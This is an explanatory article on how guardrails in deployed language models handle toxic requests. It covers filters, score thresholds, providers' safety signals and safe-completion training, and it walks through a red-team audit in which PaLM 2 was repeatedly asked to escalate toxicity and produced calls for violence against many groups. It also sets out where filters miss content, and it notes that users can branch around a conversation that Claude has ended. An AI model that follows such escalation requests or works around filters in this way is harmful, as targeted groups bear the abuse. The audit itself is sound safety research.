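# Do guardrails in deployed language models stop escalating toxicity, and what does a safety violation signal show?

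## What are guardrails, and how do they judge that a text is toxic?

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic train these models on huge collections of human writing, which include a great deal of abuse, so a model with only this training can produce abuse too. A guardrail is any mechanism that a provider uses to keep a deployed model (one available to the public or paying customers) from producing harmful text. Some guardrails are behaviors added to the model through further training, and others are separate programs that run alongside it. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* uses the word more narrowly, for "a named collection of controls" on a model's inputs and outputs.

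Toxicity, in the broad sense, is abusive, hateful or threatening language. A single blunt request for it is easier to handle than a user who repeatedly asks the model to make its last response more toxic.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a local newspaper runs a chatbot on its website, using a model rented from a large provider, and a reader types, "Write something nasty about my neighbour."

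A request may first go through an input filter. A safety filter is a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) that scores a text and can block it, and an input filter does this to the user's message before the model responds. If the filter blocks the message, the user gets no response text, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, which covers the company's Gemini models. Because an input filter checks only the request, it can't catch a toxic answer to a request that looks harmless. The filter may also be off, since the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to Google's *Safety settings*.

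The newspaper has probably also written a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before every conversation, such as to stick to local news and keep it civil. A system prompt changes what the model is likely to write, but it doesn't block anything, and the model can fail to follow it. Google advises developers to combine such instructions with filters, and calls the filters "a guardrail, not an instruction". Providers can also add instructions to the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can do this immediately when one of its classifiers detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.

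Then the model runs, with the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new request as its input. Providers train models to turn down certain requests, and a response in which the model declines in its own words is called a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for tactics or planning that could enable violence, while leaving room for neutral questions about the subject. This training makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The model generates a refusal word by word like any other text, so different phrasing or a different conversation history can change how likely it is to refuse.

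A model doesn't always either comply or refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the document that describes that model's safety testing, introduces "safe-completions", a form of training based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user's intent is allowed or forbidden. The reader with the neighbour might get a gentle joke about hedge trimming, and anyone who counts refusals has to decide whether that is one.

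An output filter can check the model's text before the reader sees it. It judges the text itself and can withhold it, showing the reader an error or a stock message instead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes the same two checks for pictures, one on the request and one on the finished image. Microsoft has two more checkpoints in preview for agents, which are models that act through other software. One checks what the agent proposes to send to a tool, and the other checks what the tool returns.

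An output block differs from a refusal because the model has already complied with the request when the filter blocks its response. The two can look the same to the user unless the system sends a safety violation signal, which is a message, error code or rating showing that a filter has blocked something.

The slowest layer works on accounts. Anthropic can warn users or close their accounts, and in some risky areas it summarises many interactions together to find misuse that shows up only in aggregate. At OpenAI, automated systems pass flagged conversations to trained human reviewers, who look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI looks this widely because a message that seems harmless alone may belong to a harmful pattern, as can happen when toxicity escalates slowly.

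Stacking layers like this is called defence-in-depth. Developers are adopting it to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). If an input filter missed one in five bad exchanges, and an output filter independently missed one in five, only one in twenty-five would get past both. This calculation assumes that the filters' errors are independent. Two classifiers with similar training data may well miss the same texts, and then the second adds little.

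### What counts as toxic

The definition that research has leaned on most comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that built a toxicity classifier with the name Perspective API. In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a toxic comment is one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. So there are two tests, one of tone and one of effect on the reader, and they come apart quickly. Take some invented comments:

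- "Only a fool puts pineapple on pizza."
- "You people are always late."
- "He called me a worthless clown, so I quit the forum."

The pizza comment is rude, but hardly anyone would leave a discussion over it. The comment about lateness is a grumble if a coach says it to a football team, but much nastier if the speaker has just learned where the listener's family comes from. The last comment contains the harshest words, but the speaker is the victim. A rater who sees only the sentence, without the speaker or the conversation, has to guess at all of this, and raters will guess differently.

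Careful instructions to raters would help with some of it, but Jigsaw's did not, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers have used the tool. Under the published definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the scheme for human raters accepted either one alone. Raters can therefore label the pizza comment toxic even though it doesn't meet the published definition, and the classifier learns from their labels. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments make people leave, and cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

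Raters also disagree because of who they are. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had been harassed were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Training raters can't remove these differences, and it would be odd to want it to. Choosing a single "correct" label for a borderline comment therefore partly means choosing whose reaction counts.

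Hate speech is narrower than toxicity. It attacks people over protected characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin, and can do so in polite sentences. A tool that measures rudeness may therefore score it low. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that used Perspective's toxicity score to answer questions about hate speech without mentioning the difference.

### From a text to a block

A filter has to turn all this into a number. In a classifier like Perspective, a neural network that has learned from human labels takes in the text and puts out a score between 0 and 1. A guard model, which is a language model with special training for moderation, gets there through words. It receives the text, often with a written policy, and its next word should be "safe" or "unsafe". The network gives each of those words a probability, and the score is the share that goes to "unsafe":

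score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

If a guard model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "unsafe" and 0.2 to "safe", the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark for moderation systems, uses the same two probabilities to measure a guard model's confidence.

The filter then blocks any text whose score is at or above a set threshold. Some scores estimate how likely the text is to be unsafe, while others rate how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader may find the second more severe. Google's Gemini API blocks based on probability, while Microsoft's *Default safety policies* sets thresholds for severity.

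Filters make two kinds of error. They let unsafe text through (a miss) or block acceptable text (a false alarm). The table shows both at three thresholds, using invented comments and scores.

| Comment | Human verdict | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bus was late again. | acceptable | 0.04 | passes | passes | passes |
| I disagree with every word of this. | acceptable | 0.18 | passes | passes | passes |
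| This soup is garbage. | acceptable | 0.46 | false alarm | passes | passes |
| He called me a worthless clown, so I quit the forum. | acceptable | 0.66 | false alarm | false alarm | passes |
| People like you should not have a say here. | toxic | 0.35 | blocked | miss | miss |
| Nobody would notice if you left. | toxic | 0.58 | blocked | blocked | miss |
| You are a stupid liar. | toxic | 0.77 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
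| Shut up, you pathetic moron. | toxic | 0.94 | blocked | blocked | blocked |

With a threshold of 0.3, the filter blocks every toxic comment but also half of the acceptable ones. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lets through all the acceptable comments, but also half of the toxic ones. No threshold classifies all eight comments correctly because the victim's complaint scores higher than two of the real attacks, so only a better classifier could fix this.

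Which setting is best depends on how common toxic text is and on what each error costs. Hu writes the expected cost as

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is the share of harmful text, FA the false-alarm rate among acceptable texts, Miss the miss rate among harmful ones, and λ the cost of a miss in units of one false alarm. Hu uses the formula to choose between models, and it works for thresholds too. Put in the rates from the table and suppose that 5% of traffic is toxic. Then the strict 0.3 setting beats the lax 0.7 setting only if one miss costs more than nineteen false alarms. A newspaper chatbot and a children's homework helper could reasonably answer that differently.

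*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on a new guard model, acknowledges that the share of harmful text is often unknown in practice, and uses the standard threshold of 0.5 to compare guards. Every published miss rate is measured at a particular threshold, which is often chosen because it is the usual one.

### The scorers that researchers use

Researchers also need scorers to decide whether a model's output is toxic. For most of a decade, the default was Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores a comment for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

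Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, presents a Perspective score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that reading, arguing that the score does not track agreement among raters. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, which resembles no real forum. Researchers label texts as toxic above a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7, often without reporting which. The scale also shifts between languages. For example, one abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A Perspective score is safer to use as a rough ranking of similar texts in one language than as a probability.

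Open guard models have taken over much of this work. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are among those that *UniGuard* (2026), another guard-model paper, calls widely used, and anyone can download a fixed version and keep it. Papers usually rank guards by F1, a single figure that combines how many harmful texts a guard catches with how many of its flags are right. That figure can hide a lot. In *Exstill* (2026), the paper's own guard came within one F1 point of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on all four overall averages, yet on one test of false alarms it flagged less than half as many texts. (The developers of a guard are not neutral judges of it, but the point about F1 stands whoever ran the test.)

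The remaining option is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is harmful and use its answer as the score. Hu ran six such judges and four open guards on the same items from existing benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. Among the judges, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. For two of the four judges that Hu retested, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" could turn over-flagging into under-flagging or the reverse. All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average judge, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items. Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

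These were small models, mostly from 2024, and the test was in English with no long conversations. The newer gpt-5.4-mini did better, with 9.7% false alarms, but it still missed 19.4% of the harmful items.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective because, it says, AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate.

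Comparing Perspective results over time was already risky. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of about 100,000 text snippets with Perspective scores from 2020 or earlier, for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper reports a 49% drop, but its counts give 46%.) The text was the same, but Jigsaw had retrained the classifier, and the researchers found that it hadn't announced some of its updates. They also rescored the saved outputs of 37 language models on a public leaderboard, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd for the share of its outputs that counted as toxic.

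Their remedy was to rescore all texts with the current version before comparing them. From January 2027, nobody can do that with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, but the archive can't provide scores for new texts. The obvious replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name that always refers to the latest version, so the model can change without notice, just as Perspective did. If a guard model follows a written policy, whoever writes that policy decides what counts as toxic.

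A toxicity rate from 2023 will be comparable with one from 2027 only if the earlier researchers kept the texts and someone scores both sets with the same fixed model or the same human raters. If a study published only its Perspective scores, later researchers can't make that comparison.

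## What counts as a safety violation signal in a deployed system?

Researchers' scorers rate text after it has been generated, but testers of a running system depend on what the provider's own filters report, and those reports differ a good deal between companies. "The guardrail triggered" can mean that a filter rejected the request, that a filter withheld a finished answer, that a second model answered in place of the first, or that the provider restricted the whole account. People also use the phrase when the model itself declined, which may involve no filter at all.

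### PaLM 2's filter

Google documented in detail the safety filter for PaLM 2, the model that researchers asked for increasingly toxic text in 2023. Developers used the model through the PaLM API, an interface that let their programs send it requests. According to Google, the filter estimated the probability of harm in six categories: derogatory, toxic, sexual, violent, dangerous and medical. "Derogatory" meant negative comments about someone's identity or protected characteristics, and "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or profane text. "Medical" meant content related to medical topics, so a question about a rash could in principle trigger a safety block.

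The filter reported each probability as negligible, low, medium or high. Developers could set a block threshold for each category and change it with every request. "Block few" stopped only text with a high probability of harm, "block some" stopped medium and high, and "block most" stopped low and above. "Block none" allowed everything except core harms, such as content that endangers children, which Google always blocked.

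It is less clear which threshold applied when a developer didn't set one, because Google described the default in two ways in the same document. The overview said it was medium and above for all six categories. The list of settings gave that default for only four of them, and put derogatory and toxic text under the stricter "block most". Text with a low probability of being toxic would pass under the first default but not the second, so a toxicity study that reports only "default settings" leaves the threshold unclear. The researchers might still be able to find out, since a single toxicity block with a rating of "low" would show that the stricter default applied.

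When the filter blocked something for safety, the API returned the category (such as "toxicity"), the harm probability (such as "high") and the settings for that request. It didn't return the blocked text, which limits what an auditor can conclude from a block.

PaLM 2's filter, like the Gemini API's, blocked content based on how likely it was to be unsafe, not how severe it was, so a "high" rating didn't mean "very toxic". Google's example compares a robot that punches with one that slashes. If the filter rated the punch as high and the slashing as medium, the "block few" setting would block the punch and let the slashing through. The same can happen with insults. "You are an idiot" is fairly mild but almost certainly rude, whereas a menacing remark with no rude words may get a lower rating. A series of outputs can therefore become much more severe while the ratings stay level or even fall.

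### What changed with Gemini

Google has changed its definitions of the Gemini models' filter categories. An older Gemini guide defined hate speech as rude, disrespectful or profane content, which had been PaLM's definition of "toxic". The current guide limits the label to content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people with certain attributes. The new wording doesn't necessarily mean that Google changed the classifier, but a "hate speech" block in an old log may have been a response to mere rudeness.

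Gemini's default thresholds have also changed. The older guide again gave two versions, with medium and above in one paragraph and "block none" for newer stable models in another. The default is now "off", which Google attributes to "the model's inherent safety", though built-in protections against core harms stay on. Because the hate speech filter is off by default, anyone who tests a current Gemini model for hateful text with default settings is mostly testing the model's training.

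If a developer does turn the filters on, the signal depends on the interface. In the older one, as Google describes it, a blocked request and a blocked answer showed up in different fields. Each came with a list of ratings, and a marker showed which category had caused the block. The newer interface returns an error with the code "safety" for either event. In Google's sample error, the message ends "Please modify your input and retry", which makes it look as though the request was at fault, although the same code covers a blocked answer. The sample contains no category or rating. (Codes for jailbreaks, prohibited content and blocklists do apply to the input alone. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around the safety measures.)

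The older interface also has two settings that let everything through. With "block none", the filter still returns its ratings of the text, while with "off" it returns none. A researcher who wants both the toxic text and its ratings needs "block none", which the newer interface doesn't list.

Google Cloud, the company's service for business customers, offers the same models with a more elaborate filter. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, this filter gives each text a probability score and a separate severity score. By default, it blocks a text if either score reaches the threshold, so a text can be blocked for severity even when its probability score is low. The service's web console uses only the probability score, so the same answer could pass in the console and be blocked through the API, even with the threshold set to "medium" in both.

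Severity labels apparently don't correspond to the same scores in every category. In Google's sample responses, a score of 0.22 counts as medium for harassment, while 0.28 counts as low for hate speech.

Google Cloud can also return an empty answer for reasons unrelated to toxicity. The service can stop an answer that repeats existing material at length or contains sensitive personal information, and it has a separate code for each reason. The code "other" can mean that the service doesn't support the language. A comparison of languages that counts every missing answer as a safety block would therefore overcount blocks in unsupported languages.

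### Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and adds its own filter. By default, the filter blocks requests and answers that it rates medium severity or higher for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm, and lets low-severity text through. Microsoft's example of low-severity hate is a plain personal insult, so quite a lot of everyday rudeness should get through. Microsoft trained and tested these text filters in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

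If the filter blocks a request, the call fails with an HTTP 400 error, the general code for a bad request, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. If it blocks an answer, the call counts as a success, and the response gives "content_filter" as the reason the text stopped. The sample error for a blocked request contains the message "The response was filtered", even though the filter blocked the prompt, and only another field shows this. When an application streams an answer (shows it piece by piece as the model writes), the user can read the beginning before the filter stops it.

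When Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only trace is an error message inside a response that otherwise looks normal. A tester who saves only the text would wrongly record that the filter had found nothing wrong with it. Microsoft can attach a severity label for each category even to answers that pass, so a "safe" label shows that the filter ran.

OpenAI's main tool for toxicity scores text without blocking it. Developers can ask for moderation scores alongside an answer, and OpenAI then scores both the request and the answer in categories that include hate and harassment. The model answers as usual, and the developer has to decide whether the application shows the result. Like PaLM 2's ratings, the scores measure confidence that the text belongs in a category. OpenAI warns that a refusal can also trigger a flag, because it may discuss the harmful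 content the model is declining to provide. A study that counted flags as failures would therefore misclassify some successful refusals.

OpenAI does reject some requests itself. *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, an August 2025 thread on the company's developer forum, contains a user's post showing an error with the code "invalid_prompt". The error message, that the prompt was "flagged as potentially violating our usage policy", includes no category or score. As the title suggests, the users thought these were false alarms, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell from that message what the classifier had detected.

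Most of the blocks OpenAI documents concern dangers other than toxicity. They can confuse a toxicity test, mainly because a block isn't always a response to the latest request. For GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. A customer who repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the customer can lose access. OpenAI may also delay a streamed answer while it runs more checks. It currently aims its restrictions on individual users at suspicious biological and chemical activity.

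According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the error code "cyber_policy" can mean that OpenAI has suspended access after a pattern of suspicious activity. A harmless prompt could therefore get this error because of what someone at the same company sent earlier. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the code can also mean that a single request looked suspicious.

OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* describes alerts about risky actions by AI agents, such as unintended access to data. Each alert has a field called "request_paused". Despite its name, the field records whether OpenAI managed to register a block and doesn't confirm that the agent's response stopped.

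In Anthropic's API, the stop reason "refusal" is a safety violation signal because it means that a separate classifier intervened. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when Claude itself declines, the API returns an ordinary text response. The classifier's "refusal" arrives as a successful response with HTTP code 200, so a tester who counts errors would catch Azure's blocked prompts but miss this signal.

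The signal can include a policy area. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five, and none is specifically for hate or abuse. A block on toxic text would presumably fall under "general_harms" or have no category. Some areas have little to do with protecting people. One covers requests that could help build competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts in its commercial terms, and another covers attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning.

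Developers can also have another Claude model take over when the classifier blocks a request. The tester then gets an answer, possibly a toxic one, from a model they didn't mean to test. The response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so a tester who keeps the full record can see the switch. For about an hour afterwards, the system can send later turns straight to the replacement without marking a new handover. A tester who runs an escalation chain and saves only the text could attribute part of it to the wrong model.

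If there is no replacement, the application has to remove or rephrase the blocked turn, or clear the conversation, because continuing with the turn unchanged leads to more blocks. A chain that continues after any of these changes is not quite the same conversation.

The same hateful request, sent to all four companies with default settings, can produce four different records. For current models, only Microsoft documents a filter specifically for hate that is on by default. Because of settings alone, Azure could return many hate speech signals and Gemini none, even if the two models wrote equally toxic text.

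### When the model itself holds back

A refusal reaches the tester as text, with the same completion status as an ordinary answer, so a person or a classifier has to read the answers to count refusals. OpenAI's safe-completions make refusals harder to count.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why OpenAI changed its training. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, two versions of the same technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, declined to give the details even for the neutral version. Instead, it pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

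The training has two stages. First the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each answer gets the reward

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has an s of 0 and so earns nothing, however helpful it is. An answer can count as helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering something useful in its place.

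Take the newspaper reader who wants something nasty about a neighbour. With invented scores, the rewards might look like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vicious attack on the neighbour | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A slightly cruel joke | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A refusal with an offer to draft a polite complaint | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
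| A gentle joke about hedge trimming | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |

The gentle joke gets the highest reward, as OpenAI would want, but the slightly cruel joke still gets a much higher reward than the flat refusal. If the safety grader scores a little cruelty as a minor violation, this reward can favour mildly toxic text over an unhelpful refusal. How much that matters depends on how the grader scores mild insults and how often the model finds a harmless alternative that scores better.

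To test the method, Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. In their cleanest comparison, two models differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which seem legitimate but could lead to harm if the answer is detailed enough. On openly malicious prompts the two were about equally safe. The prompts included hate speech, but more than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, and that is where most of the dual-use cases were. A demand for abuse is usually open about what it wants, so the improvement may not carry over to it. (The researchers work for OpenAI, and a model did much of the grading.)

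GPT-5's reply about the fireworks begins with "Sorry" and then gives a good deal of general help. A program that searches for apologies would classify it as a refusal, while a human reader could reasonably call it a partial answer. With toxic requests, a partial answer might be a milder insult than the user asked for. In an escalation chain, researchers must decide whether such a reply counts as complying with that step, and the depth they report depends on their decision.

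Disclaimers can cause the opposite mistake, in which compliance is counted as a refusal. A model may write that it doesn't endorse hateful language and then produce the hateful text anyway. The user can easily delete the disclaimer, but a search for phrases such as "I don't endorse" could record the response as a refusal, and no filter signal would correct the error.

A model can also end the conversation. Anthropic gave two of its models this ability in August 2025, for rare cases when a user is persistently harmful or abusive. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the main reason was the models' possible welfare. The company remains highly uncertain whether they have moral status, but regards this as an easy precaution in case they do.

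Claude can end an abusive conversation after several refusals, according to The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*. The reporter tried to trigger this, but Claude kept chatting. When Claude does end a conversation, the thread locks, but the user can start a new one or branch off from an earlier message, according to *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic*. An abusive user could therefore return to the point before the refusals began and try a different approach. Anthropic added the feature to its consumer chat interfaces, so researchers who test through the API wouldn't have seen it.

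The table lists these events by the layer that acted. The third column applies to a tester who can see the full API response. An ordinary chatbot user would usually see less.

| Event | Layer that acted | What an outsider sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | Input filter | An error or block code, sometimes with a category and rating | What the model would have written |
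| Blocked answer | Output filter | A stop code and no text, or only the beginning of a streamed answer | The withheld text and how bad it was |
| Gemini's newer "safety" error | Input or output filter | One code for both events | Whether the request or the answer caused the block |
| Moderation flag at OpenAI | Classifier that scores but doesn't block | The full answer with scores for request and answer | What the developer's application will do with the flag |
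| Switch to another Claude model | Classifier, then the replacement model | An answer, with the replacement's name in the record | What the first model would have written |
| Restricted account | Account monitoring | Errors, possibly even for harmless requests | Which earlier requests led to the restriction |
| Refusal | The model | Ordinary text that declines | Whether training or the system prompt caused it |
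| Partial answer | The model | Milder or more general text than the user asked for | What the model left out, and why |
| Disclaimer with toxic text | The model, which complied | The toxic text and a warning | Whether a filter checked the text, if no ratings came with it |
| Ended conversation | The model, in Anthropic's consumer chat | A locked thread | What finally made the model end it |
| Filter off or not working | None | An ordinary answer, with an error note on Azure if the filter failed | How the filter would have rated the text |

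## What happened when PaLM 2 was asked for ever more toxic text?

PaLM 2's filter returned detailed ratings and let developers choose its thresholds, so outsiders could study it more closely than its competitors' filters. In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, Khorramrouz, Dutta and colleagues (2023) at the Rochester Institute of Technology asked the model to make a sentence about a group of people more toxic. They then asked it to make its own answer more toxic, and kept going until the filter blocked something or the text began to repeat. In 2024, Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same main title, with results for nine other models.

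### How a chain worked

Each chain began with a sentence describing the members of some group as either nice people or not nice people. The researchers asked PaLM 2 to make the sentence more toxic, by editing it or rewriting it completely, and allowed it to add other groups. They then gave the model its own answer with the same instruction. A chain ended when the filter blocked something or when the model repeated a text it had already produced in that chain. A chain's depth is the number of steps the model complied with before the chain ended.

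An invented chain about a less vulnerable group shows the mechanics:

| Step | Text in the request | Model's answer | Highest rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuba players are nice people. | Tuba players are loud and rather dim. | low | The answer goes into step 2 |
| 2 | Tuba players are loud and rather dim. | Tuba players are loud idiots, and trombonists are worse. | medium | The answer goes into step 3 |
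| 3 | Tuba players are loud idiots, and trombonists are worse. | withheld | high | The chain ends |

This chain has a depth of 2, because the third request returned no text.

Each step was an independent request containing only the instruction and the latest text, so neither the model nor the filter had any record of how far the text had moved from the first sentence. Dutta and colleagues compare the method to the fable of the frog that stays in the pot because the water heats up slowly, but the comparison is inexact because every request openly asked for more toxicity. The researchers didn't disguise the request or give the model a character to play, so a model could have refused at the first step based on the instruction alone.

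A block could come from the request or from the answer. Khorramrouz and colleagues gave PaLM 2 some abusive comments and asked only whether the text was in English. The answer could hardly be offensive, yet the filter still blocked the exchange, so the request must have been the cause. They also found starting sentences that led to a block with some sampling settings and not with others. Since the request was the same each time, the difference probably lay in what the model wrote. Google's developer reference also said that the safety feedback covered blocks of "the input and/or response".

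The team ran the procedure for 1,266 groups (193 nationalities, 1,023 ethnic groups and 50 religions). They had PaLM 2 list the religions to ensure that its training data covered them. Otherwise, a critic could have argued that the model produced abuse about small ethnic groups only because its training data contained so little else about them.

Each sentence went through 30 combinations of temperature and top-k, two settings that control how a model picks its next word. A higher temperature gives less likely words more chance, and top-k limits the choice to the k most likely words. With 2,532 different starting sentences (1,266 × 2), that makes 75,960 runs. Runs that start from the same sentence aren't independent tests, but repeating them makes sense because a real user who gets blocked can try again. The settings made little difference to depth. The shortest chains came with the default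 settings, a temperature of 0 and a top-k of 40.

In all these runs, the researchers set the adjustable filter to block only text with a "high" probability of harm in at least one of its six categories. This was the least strict setting that still blocked anything.

### What PaLM 2 wrote

In 70,477 runs, or 93%, PaLM 2 produced at least one "toxic expansion", the researchers' term for each new version of the text. The average was 5.1 expansions. Results differed by the kind of group in the starting sentence:

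| Starting group | Number of groups | First request blocked | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 50 | 23.8% | 3.53 |
| Nationalities | 193 | 10.75% | 5.01 |
| Ethnic groups | 1,023 | 5.41% | 5.21 |

The filter blocked text least often for ethnic groups, many of which are minorities. These groups account for about four-fifths of the runs, so the overall average mostly describes them. The filter may have been better at recognising hostility towards well-known religions than towards small ethnic groups, or the model may have written harsher things about religions. The block rates alone can't show which explanation is right, because the API withheld the blocked text.

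At an average of 5.1 expansions per run, PaLM 2 wrote roughly 387,000 texts. To limit how much of this anyone had to read, the team judged the harm mostly through aggregate analyses and inspected some texts by hand. The depth figures therefore count completed steps, and no person confirmed that every step was more toxic than the last.

In the inspected texts, PaLM 2 often used familiar stereotypes. Each further step added new groups or intensified the attack on one of them, often with calls for physical violence, though neither starting sentence mentioned violence.

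The first expansion was always about the group in the starting sentence, but later ones moved to other groups. Jews, Muslims, Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people were among the most frequent targets. The starting sentences covered only religions, nationalities and ethnic groups, so none mentioned women, immigrants or LGBTQ+ people. The instruction allowed new groups without suggesting any, so the choice of targets reflects associations the model had learned. This is consistent with Google's technical report on PaLM 2, which, according to Khorramrouz and colleagues, had already acknowledged higher rates of toxicity for some groups, including Jews, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people.

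To study these associations, the team trained a word embedding on the expansions. A word embedding places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. The names of most religions ended up near one another, but "Muslims" and "Jews" ended up near words for terrorism and greed. This didn't change when the researchers removed the chains that had started with a negative sentence about either group.

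The researchers also found that 65.39% of expansions contained "should", "must", "have to" or "need to", often followed by words for extermination and deportation. After phrases such as "should not be allowed to", the most common verbs were "vote", "marry", "adopt", "live" and "transition". Words like "should" and "must" also appear in the model's disclaimers, such as a statement that people "should all strive to be more tolerant", so 65.39% isn't the share of expansions that called for harm.

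To see how often PaLM 2 added such a disclaimer to its worst texts, the team checked 300 expansions that contained at least one of five words or phrases for killing, with 100 each from the religious, national and ethnic chains. The vast majority had no disclaimer. In some expansions, the model instead attributed the abuse to a third party, by claiming that one group says terrible things about another. That is hardly a safeguard, and it can insult both groups.

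The important finding is that the filter rated some texts calling for mass killing below "high". Dutta and colleagues describe it as a catastrophic safety failure that none of the returned texts was rated "high", but that follows from the design, because the filter blocked anything it rated "high" and the API didn't return blocked text.

### Other wording, other starting points

The result might have depended on the wording of a single instruction, so the team also tested ten paraphrases written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Half of them used "identity groups" instead of "target groups". The paraphrases produced similar chains. The team also replaced the two bland starting sentences with stereotypes from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about minorities, using five for each of eight groups. PaLM 2 escalated those too, and it produced escalating toxicity even when the request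 contained only the name of a group.

The most useful variation removed the permission to add other groups, the most obviously leading part of the instruction. PaLM 2 then added fewer groups, but still added some. In one chain about a small ethnic group, it went on to attack Jews, Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and disabled people without being invited to. So the permission increased the drift to other groups but doesn't fully explain it.

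The method also worked on groups not defined by ethnicity or religion. Chains about Democrats and Republicans ended in calls to get rid of them, and a text about vegans proposed locking them up and making them eat meat.

Khorramrouz and colleagues report these checks as examples with "qualitatively similar" results. The effect therefore didn't depend on one form of words, but we can't tell from the examples whether another wording would have produced chains as long or blocks as rare.

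### Would the default settings have stopped it?

The main objection to the audit is that the researchers set the filter to allow everything rated below "high", and then criticised it for letting through hateful text with lower ratings. The default filter was stricter. If it would have blocked the same texts, the audit shows what PaLM 2 could produce with relaxed settings, not that its guardrails failed.

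The appendix prints the filter's ratings next to many of the examples, so this can be tested. Google's guide gives two defaults. Of 50 examples with a full set of ratings, the milder default, "medium", would have blocked 41. The stricter one, which blocked derogatory and toxic text rated "low" or higher, would have blocked all 50, because every example was rated at least "low" for "derogatory".

These numbers aren't rates for the whole dataset, because the researchers picked the examples to illustrate the problem. Some of the printed texts are also excerpts, and their ratings presumably apply to the full output. Still, the choice of default matters a great deal, as one chain that the appendix prints in four steps makes clear:

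| Step | What the text did | Derogatory | Toxic | Violent | "Medium" default | Stricter default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Called for killing the members of one religion | low | low | low | passes | blocked |
| 2 | Added a call to exterminate a second group | low | low | low | passes | blocked |
| 3 | Added attacks on several more groups | low | medium | low | blocked | blocked |
| 4 | Added disabled people and called for their deaths | low | low | low | passes | blocked |

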